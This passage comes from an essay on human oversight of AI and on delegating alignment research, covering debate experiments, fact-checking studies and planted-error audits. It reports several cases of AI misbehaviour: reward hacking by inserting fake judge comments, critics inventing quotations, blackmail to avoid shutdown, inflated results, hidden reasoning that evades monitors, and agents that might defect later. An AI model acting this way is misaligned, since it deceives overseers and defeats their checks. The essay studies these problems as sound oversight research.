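Recchia and colleagues then tested whether people could find a model's errors by doing their own research. They recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers estimated how likely each answer was to be right, then saw GPT-4's answer. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half also received questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research. Everyone then spent about 20 minutes per question looking for the answer online, without AI.

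GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. People were right 73% of the time with the guiding questions and 74% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accepting every GPT-4 answer would have worked about as well and saved each person around 16 hours of research.

The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, although their confidence in those rose less. Many took the lack of contrary evidence as support. One participant, after finding nothing that disputed a wrong answer, wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

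Finding nothing wrong with an answer is only weak evidence that it is right if the search would probably have missed a mistake. Suppose a person's research exposes 30% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on right ones. If she starts out 75% confident, she should become 81% confident when she finds nothing and drop to zero when she finds a mistake. Her average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall to about 57%. The freelancers' average confidence in wrong answers rose, so they seem to have given too much weight to finding nothing. But GPT-4 got only 12 questions wrong, so misleading search results for a few of them could explain part of the rise.

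The guiding questions may have failed because many of them were poor. Experts reviewed the ones written for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, and thought only 39% would help a non-expert find the right answer. A current model would probably write better guiding questions, but also more convincing arguments for its wrong answers.

In an earlier experiment, 192 people chatted with a model that was right 75% of the time on its own. People who only chatted were right 69% of the time, while those who first read the model's arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time. A longer version of *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong. Overall, though, they were still no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer the model gave.

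### Giving people the cases the AI is unsure about

People may help more if they check only the cases where the AI is likely to be wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from replies by Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged whether each sentence was accurate. The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of its confidence.

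The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online were right on 75.1%, or 80.6% when several of them voted on each sentence. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right on only 60.5% and the votes were right on 71.3%. Using the votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then showed people different parts of the AI's work to see which helped with the uncertain sentences. Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped people a lot when the AI was right, but when the AI was wrong, it made them significantly less accurate than they were alone. Showing the AI's overall verdict with its confidence also led people to rely on it too much. Showing two opposing cases, as in a short debate, had no clear effect, perhaps because people ignored them.

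Search results with selected quotations were the only display that helped people when the AI was right without reducing their accuracy when it was wrong. Accuracy on individual ratings rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right. It also rose from 61.5% to 64.0% when the AI was wrong, but that increase could be due to chance. In a larger round with this display, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Irons and colleagues similarly found that a few relevant paragraphs helped people more than an AI's explanation did.

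The combination of people and AI clearly beat deferring to the AI, but the quotations may have helped less than the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% suggests. Some of the people who saw them had practised in earlier rounds, while the 89.3% came from people in the first round. In a later round, people working without help had improved so much that the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence together made people do worse.

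The method also misses any error the AI makes confidently. The AI was wrong on about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, and only about 111 of those were among the 280 that people checked. More than half of its errors went unchecked, and checking the uncertain cases better would not catch them.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) found a much smaller benefit on a wider range of work. Its questions tested specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, understanding of long texts and the detection of deception. The AI, GPT-5-mini, was right 68.9% of the time, and sending people the questions it was less confident about raised accuracy to only 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence predicted poorly which questions those were. On the deception questions, its confidence did not predict whether it was right.

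On 122 questions where the AI was especially unsure, people answered 28.4% correctly on their own and 38.3% after seeing the AI's two most likely answers with brief explanations. The AI alone scored 37.7%, so people with help did about as well as they would have by accepting its first choice. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the second increase could be due to chance.

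Xu, Dahmani and colleagues interpret this difference as a sign of overreliance. That is plausible, because people tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was correct. But the two increases amount to only about eight extra right answers out of 46 and four out of 76, so the difference is uncertain. Wrong AI suggestions also didn't lower people's average accuracy here, whereas they did for the laypeople judging photographs of moles.

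In another version, the AI split each question into about nine parts, answered the ones it was confident about, asked people about the rest and then combined the answers. This time, people improved no more when the AI was right than when it was wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues take this as a further sign that showing people an AI's answers makes them rely on it too much.

Splitting questions into sub-questions worked well for some long texts and factual searches but did not help with any of the three sets of deception questions. When the task was to decide whether an AI was acting suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, GPT-5-mini wrote sub-questions about gardening. People could answer all of them correctly without considering whether the AI was deceiving anyone. A better prompt might fix this case, but someone would have to notice that the sub-questions left out deception.

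In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing court papers with an AI assistant generally did better than both people working alone and the AI alone. The papers were for default judgments, which are rulings against people who haven't responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers with the assistant accepted some wrong recommendations that people without it would have avoided, but they caught most of the AI's mistakes. Court papers can be checked against specific legal requirements, so the result is encouraging for work with clear criteria but is weaker evidence about tasks without them.

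### Watching two AIs argue

The early debate experiments used judges who knew less than the debaters. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about long texts they hadn't fully read. In later experiments, judges did better with debate than with a single adviser when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. When the debaters had no such text, judges didn't consistently do better with debate than by answering directly.

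*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of debate on 507 people, using topics few of them knew, such as "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

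Debate can help people correct mistaken beliefs about subjects they don't know. People who read a debate improved their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while those who questioned a single adviser, which argued for the false statement half the time, did not improve. When several people read the same debate and voted, with more weight given to those who felt more confident, the group was right 65.3% of the time.

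However, the experiment didn't compare debate with asking an AI for its own best answer. Most of the leading commercial models that Carro and colleagues tested as judges picked the true statement about 85% of the time or more before reading any debate. People would probably have done much better by asking one of these models than by reading two AIs argue. The experiment shows that true arguments had an advantage with these readers, but not that debate works better than deferring to an AI.

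### Training models through debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate mainly as a way to train models. A model that has to defend its answers against criticism might learn to give sound answers. An AI would usually act as the judge, because training requires far more verdicts than people could give. The danger is judge hacking, where a model learns to persuade the judge without being right.

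Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward. The researchers trained a model on difficult maths problems and rewarded it when a weaker model accepted its answers. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

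Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy rose and then fell. The model had learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic. About 30% of the way through training, it did this in roughly 90% of its solutions.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that attacked each solution before the judge voted. The solver was rewarded for the share of votes it won, and the critic for the share the solver lost. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy then stayed close to its peak. This stability may matter more than the two extra points, because without known answers nobody could tell when accuracy had started to fall.

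But the critic also learned to hack the judge. With no length limit, it won almost every debate by writing long attacks, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words. Against a weaker judge, it invented quotations from the solution. Wells and colleagues (2026) report in *Research update* that a critic learned to agree with a solution at first and condemn it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, although the solver's accuracy still improved.

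In a post with the same title as the DeepMind paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the truth is. They accept that the critic may lie, because a laboratory would discard the critic's arguments and use only the solver's answers. This makes sense for training, but someone reading a debate to decide whether a particular safety study is sound would have to detect any lies herself.

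Rewarding an AI critic for winning gives it a reason to lie, and it may not be necessary. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* chose the best of many attempts in place of training, which takes more compute. Adding an ordinary critic reduced judge hacking on programming tasks and formal proofs, but selecting the critiques that most damaged a solution added almost nothing. In a follow-up, Pfau found that averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped much more. If this holds in full training, laboratories could get most of the benefit from ordinary critiques.

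All of these training results come from tasks whose answers software can check. Kenton and colleagues warn that an AI judge may be much worse at telling sound arguments from merely persuasive ones on questions with less clear-cut answers.

### Who checks the checker?

If the researcher needs an AI critic because she can't check an analysis, she probably can't check the critic either. She could ask a third AI to check it, but then she would have to trust that one. The problem may grow as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four oversight games. Debate worked best for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system being overseen, but all four games worked less well as that system became stronger.

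Using different models is a partial answer, because they may not make the same mistakes. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss each debate. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of different models from 58% to 64%, while panels of copies of one model got slightly worse, though that drop could be chance. In the panels of copies, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Different models may still share mistakes if they learned from similar data, so adding a second company's model doesn't make the checks independent.

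People can also test the checker on work with known errors. In the numerical model, unfamiliar work with serious consequences (L = 10) had a true gain of −0.39 because the person caught only 30% of the AI's errors. If a checker raised her catch rate to 90% without raising false alarms, the true gain would be 0.53. She could trust the checker because of its good record, without understanding its reasons, as a patient trusts a blood test.

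But the checker's record covers only the errors someone knew to include. If she caught 90% of planted errors but only 50% of those that arose in real work, the true gain would be about −0.09, and she would again do better without the AI. To break even, she would need to catch about 56% of the real errors. A laboratory can improve its estimate by adding errors that people discover later, but undiscovered errors will still be missing.

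A good checker also has to convince the judge, the person or model that makes the decision. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with the correct answers, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones much faster than it learned to persuade the judge of the truth.

A third answer is to reduce an argument to points that a person can verify. Suppose two AIs disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,000 steps. They can compare their results halfway through to find which half contains the disagreement, then do the same with that half. After about ten rounds they reach a single step, and the human judge has to check only that step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, in theory, inspecting a very small part of a debate can be enough, even for complex problems.

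Real arguments are often harder to narrow down. A dishonest debater can make what researchers call an obfuscated argument, one so tangled that an honest opponent can tell it is wrong but can't find the faulty step. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a newer form of debate that lets the honest side win without much more computing power than its opponent, if certain assumptions about the argument hold. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* still lists a solution to this problem, along with good human input, among the things debate needs.

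People could also try to catch a misleading checker by reading its reasoning. However, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what appears in that reasoning.

Even an honest debate can end at a point that nobody can verify. If two AIs argued about whether the effect of mentoring fades, the researcher could settle it by comparing the leaving rates before and after six months. But she couldn't settle an argument about whether the people who dropped out of her records early were as likely to leave as the rest, because the records don't show what those people did next. She would at least learn that the 30% depends on an assumption she can't test. A laboratory could face the same problem if AIs debated whether a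 model would lie when it saw no sign of a test.

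## Which alignment work can be handed to AI, and on what evidence?

Few people in this debate object to AI writing research code and running experiments. The disagreement is about whether AI should also choose the research questions, and about when people could accept its answers without checking them.

### Beginning with work that experiments can check

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they ask whether a score improved. In what he calls normal science, they ask whether an experiment was sound, whether the interpretation fits other data and what it predicts. In conceptual research, no experiment or proof is available in time to settle the question, so people can only think and argue about it. His examples include philosophy and, within alignment, work on new threats, overall strategies and safety cases (arguments that a system is safe enough to use).

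He counts much of alignment research as normal science. For example, researchers trained a model to write insecure code and found that it became misaligned in other ways too. Someone who doubts their explanation can usually find another experiment to test it. People have a good record of judging this sort of work, and experiments on AI models are much faster than experiments in biology.

Carlsmith would therefore automate empirical research first, then use it to find out how far people can trust AI with the rest of alignment work. In one experiment, physicists who don't specialise in string theory would work with an AI that has never seen certain recent results in that field. If they could use it to reproduce those results, their method of oversight would have worked on a subject they couldn't judge alone. In another experiment, researchers would train an AI on easy problems and test it on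 harder ones that people can still check, before trusting it with problems that people can't check.

The last step is the weakest. Carlsmith accepts that conceptual fields have fewer known answers to test against, so someone would still have to judge whether a method that worked for string theory will also work for arguments about scheming. He is cautiously optimistic that people could build a trustworthy AI researcher without major conceptual advances, but he doesn't rule out needing them.

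Time is a more practical problem, because a laboratory that waits for checkable work could lose AI's help when it needs it most. Cotton-Barratt's *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026) points out that empirical alignment research needs largely the same skills as research that makes AI more capable. By the time AI has done enough empirical work to make conceptual work safe to delegate, it may also have produced far more powerful systems. According to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

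This is a strong objection to refusing all conceptual help, but people can use an idea without relying on it. If a researcher asks an AI for 20 definitions of scheming and throws away 19, she loses a few minutes on the bad ones. In the numerical model, L stays small until somebody acts on a wrong answer. A laboratory could therefore take conceptual suggestions now and still refuse to deploy a model when the case for deploying it rests on an argument that nobody can check.

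### Can people work around the fuzzy parts?

Jan Leike, who now works at Anthropic, thinks the fuzzy parts need not delay automation for long. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he argues that people can leave aligning a superintelligence to a model that does alignment research as well as they do, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. Since the model would work at their level and in their field, they could still understand what it did.

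His optimism comes from progress during 2025. In Anthropic's automated audits, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was much more aligned than the models released in May. Simple changes to the training data had almost eliminated agentic misalignment, such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. Claude was also writing nearly all the alignment team's research code. In an informal poll, the team's managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. Their answer reflects the gain they could see, since they couldn't account for errors nobody had noticed.

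Leike also reports that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite working on them for much of 2025. He suggests working around this by scoring progress on the many alignment problems where researchers can already do so, and writing detailed marking criteria for others. Models could also try many ideas, including poor ones, and then replicate the most interesting results many times. He adds that decisions that need research taste take up only a very small part of the team's time. In April, Leike (2026) wrote on X that most alignment research "is not very crisp" and takes taste to evaluate, which is why Anthropic had its agents study weak-to-strong supervision.

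But a decision that takes little time can account for much of the risk. Someone might spend an afternoon choosing what an honesty test should measure, and a poor choice could spoil a year of results.

A reply posted under *Alignment is not solved* raises the more serious problem that closely related models share mistakes, so they can't correct each other the way separate groups of scientists do. People also can't check each fuzzy judgement separately, because even a routine analysis involves many of them, such as what to plot. A model that replicates its own result 50 times may make the same bad decision each time. Leike's workarounds should work well against random errors, but different models or people need to do the replication to catch shared ones.

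### Who turns a worry into a question?

Before agents can raise a score, somebody has to decide what to score. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, expects people to go on doing this for some time. He predicts how soon AI will take over a task from five properties:

- how cheaply people can check the output;
- how precisely they can specify the task;
- how quickly feedback arrives;
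- how much training data exists;
- how many fields the task combines.

In March 2026, Africa expected AI to do nearly all well-specified technical work in alignment within 6 to 12 months. He expected it to help people by a factor of about two in turning vague concerns into precise questions, with no larger change within 18 months. He thinks most of his team's work is stuck at this step, and three of its five research agendas had yet to find the right precise questions.

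A model's "persona" is one of his examples. Before researchers can measure it, they have to decide whether it is a cluster in the model's internal activity, a hidden factor behind its answers or a state the model tends to return to. An AI can suggest 20 such definitions in a minute, but someone still has to recognise which one captures the original concern.

Handing the wrong alignment work to AI could lead to a worse model as well as waste time. Cotton-Barratt suggests that developers may be better at training aligned systems than at measuring how aligned they are. If so, thousands of agents working to raise scores on the best available measures might produce a worse model than developers would by following their own best guess about training.

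Africa calls the quantitative evidence for this part of his forecast thin, and some later results count against the idea that AI needs human direction. The agents that Chen and colleagues studied did about as well without researchers' starting ideas as with them, and in Sherburn's test the best model chose experiments better than the best expert. But in both studies people had already decided what counted as success, which is the step Africa thinks AI will be slow to take over.

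The TASTE results fit Africa's argument less well, because specialists who barely agree about research proposals might keep this work without being good at it. He also concedes that research taste might be a kind of search that AI can do, or that new ways to check alignment claims could let AI take over the work suddenly.

Wentworth thinks the main obstacle is the limits of people's own understanding. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), he recalls a comic video in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert can't convince the client that this is impossible. A laboratory that asks an AI to solve alignment may likewise not know what it needs, or whether its request makes sense. It also has to choose which AI to believe, and people who lack expertise struggle to tell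 an expert from a confident fraud.

In one of his examples, a user asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its plan, and the model answers yes. An engineer examines its internal activity and correctly finds no attempt to deceive, because the model is only producing text that would usually follow such a question. The engineer's boss wrongly concludes that the answer is trustworthy. The example fits the models of 2023 better than current ones, but people could still rule out one failure and feel reassured about all of them. They wouldn't notice the mistake, so they wouldn't know to fix it on the next attempt.

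A reviewer replied under the essay that people can understand ideas they could never have invented, so a laboratory that moved cautiously, one step at a time, could still benefit from outsourcing. Alignment researchers also know far more than the client in the video. Wentworth would answer that they know much less about the part that matters most, aligning systems smarter than people, because they have had no such systems to study.

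He advises learning more about that problem before delegating it, and he expects even partial understanding to help. But if Christiano's estimate is even roughly right, someone who spends two years learning first may finish too late. She could instead study the hard problems while AI runs the experiments she already knows how to check.

### When could people stop checking?

In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025), AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer asks when people could justifiably hand safety over to AI altogether. His goal, similar to Leike's, is for human researchers to safely replace themselves with AI agents and leave those agents the problem of aligning much more powerful systems.

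People could test such agents only on limited tasks before giving them far more responsibility. Clymer considers simulations of the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, which might go wrong as they work for longer and in stranger situations. Developers could create a varied group of these simulations, which would probably fail in slightly different ways, so that each could notice and correct the others' failures. Clymer doesn't know whether the simulations could do this. They might also share some of Yudkowsky's blind spots.

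An agent might instead do every six-month task safely while planning to defect when it is allowed to build its successor. A perfect record on those tasks would then be no evidence of how it would act when building the successor. Clymer suggests that developers might detect the thought of defecting, which he considers easier than preparing agents for completely new conditions. The UK AI Security Institute has since found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which may make such thoughts harder to detect. Developers would then have to rely more on tools that examine a model's internal activity.

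People can decide separately for each kind of work whether to hand it to AI. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* suggests that they could defer to AI fully on some tasks while still controlling or distrusting it on others. For instance, a laboratory might let AI clean its data unsupervised but still require people to approve every release. It could ask for different evidence for each kind of work.

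### Choosing tasks and reviewers

A research group can start by asking what would show that an output is wrong. The table applies this question to four kinds of alignment work.

| Work | What could show that it is wrong | A reasonable division of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Code that sends 1,000 questions to a model and records the replies | A trial run with known replies | AI writes it; people check a sample |
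| A training method that reduces sycophancy | Tests that the AI has never seen | AI proposes and tries methods; people choose the tests |
| A definition of scheming | Objections from specialists, and perhaps later experiments | AI suggests definitions and objections; people choose |
| An overall safety assessment | Possibly nothing before deployment | AI gathers evidence and looks for gaps; people decide |

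How well people can check the work is a better guide to which alignment work to hand to AI than how much time AI saves. Time saved reflects the apparent gain, which can be large even when the true gain is negative. But a group that goes only by how well it can check the work will spend its effort on problems somebody can already measure, so it should put some of the hours it saves into problems nobody can measure yet.

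If part of the work is unfamiliar, the group should find a reviewer who knows that part. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists caught roughly 45% of errors and beginners 20%. If reviewers' mistakes were independent, two experts would together catch about 70% of errors at those rates, and two beginners about 36%. A second expert who missed the same errors as the first would add nothing.

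The reviewer should see every run, not just the finished report, because Owen and Bye needed the full record to discover how the models had inflated their results. She might also write down what she expects before reading the AI's conclusion, since judging first may have made some physicians in the dermatology experiment less deferential.

People can also try a small part of the task without AI before delegating it. The researcher with the employee records could work out by hand how long 20 employees stayed. Twenty would probably be too few to show that the effect of mentoring fades, but she would soon reach someone who still worked at the firm and have to decide how to count that person. She would then have a better idea of what to ask about the AI's analysis, such as how it counted the people who dropped out of her records early.

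An alignment researcher could similarly grade 30 transcripts for deception before letting an AI grade 5,000, and the borderline cases would show her where her instructions were unclear. Shen and Tamkin found that programmers learned more without AI, which offers some indirect support for this approach.

### Making authors explain their papers

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying to ensure that authors understand the papers they submit. According to its *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The organisers expect more submissions, including more mediocre ones, and talks by authors who can't answer basic questions about their own results.

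STOC 2027 requires a 20 to 30 minute video for each paper, in which at least one author explains the results, the main ideas of the proofs and the difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let authors use AI to prepare the slides, but a human author has to appear on screen and give the talk. The video can't correct an error in the paper or supply a missing proof. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits. STOC's *Call for Papers* also limits each author to five submissions and makes the listed authors, all human, responsible for the work.

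The two previous conferences had about 800 submissions each, and the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. STOC's public list showed 1,665 before the video deadline. If every video lasted 25 minutes, watching them all once would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 programme committee members, which is a small addition to the work of reviewing the papers.

A good talk shows that an author can explain a result, but the result may still be wrong. The researcher with the employee records could give a clear talk about her 30% figure without mentioning the assumptions behind it. An author could also rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote, and viewers of a recording can't ask questions. A laboratory could improve on recorded talks by having a colleague who knows the method question the researcher in person before anyone relies on the result. STOC describes its policies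 as experiments, and it won't announce its accepted papers until February 2027.

### Hidden tests and planted errors

If an AI can see its score on a test, it can raise the score without improving what the test is meant to measure. A group should therefore keep some tests hidden until the end. A test is no longer hidden once the group tells the agents their score and lets them try again. The hidden tests should also differ in kind from the visible ones. For example, a hidden test made up of more maths problems wouldn't have shown that Anthropic's second-best weak-to-strong method made the strong model worse at coding.

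When no test can score the work, a group can test its reviewers by planting errors and counting how many they catch. Carlsmith proposes putting subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and seeing whether AI assistance helps people who miss them. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a plan to give AI safety researchers faulty outputs without telling them, but says the plan mostly wouldn't work in its current form. The group should also count how often reviewers reject sound work.

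Suppose reviewers examine 300 of an agent's outputs, chosen at random, and find no faults. If 1% of its outputs had a fault that the reviewers could see, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The reviewers can therefore be 95% confident that visible faults affect less than about 1% of outputs. The rule of three gives this limit as roughly three divided by the number of outputs examined.

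Now suppose the same reviewers caught 30% of the errors that a colleague had planted in other outputs. If they catch real errors equally often, the rate of errors they find is 0.3 times the true rate, so the limit on the true rate is 1% divided by 0.3, or about 3.3%. That allows up to about 330 errors in 10,000 outputs. To bring the limit down to 1% at this catch rate, they would have to review 1,000 outputs and again find no errors.

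The catch rate is uncertain too. If the 30% came from catching 6 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 12% to 54%, and at 12% the limit on the true error rate would be about 8%. If it came from catching 60 of 200, the range would be 24% to 37%, and at 24% the limit would be about 4%.

Planting more errors doesn't help if they are easier to spot than real ones. Reviewers may also look harder if they know a colleague has planted some. If reviewers catch 30% of planted errors but only 10% of real ones, the upper limit on the real error rate rises from 3.3% to 10%. If they never notice a certain kind of error, 300 clean reviews set no limit on how common it is.

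Correlated errors weaken the evidence even more. Suppose the 300 outputs came in ten batches of 30, and a flaw in a batch's setup would make every output in it wrong. The reviewers have then checked only ten setups, so the limit on the share that are visibly faulty is about 26%. If a reviewer who misses the flaw in one output also misses it in the other 29, a catch rate of 30% raises the limit on faulty setups to about 86%. If all 300 outputs depend on one assumption, the reviews provide almost no evidence about whether it is true.

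The method therefore works best for routine outputs, such as transcript grades or small pieces of code, that don't all depend on the same choices. A laboratory that wrote six overall safety assessments a year would need 50 years to produce 300, each about a different model.
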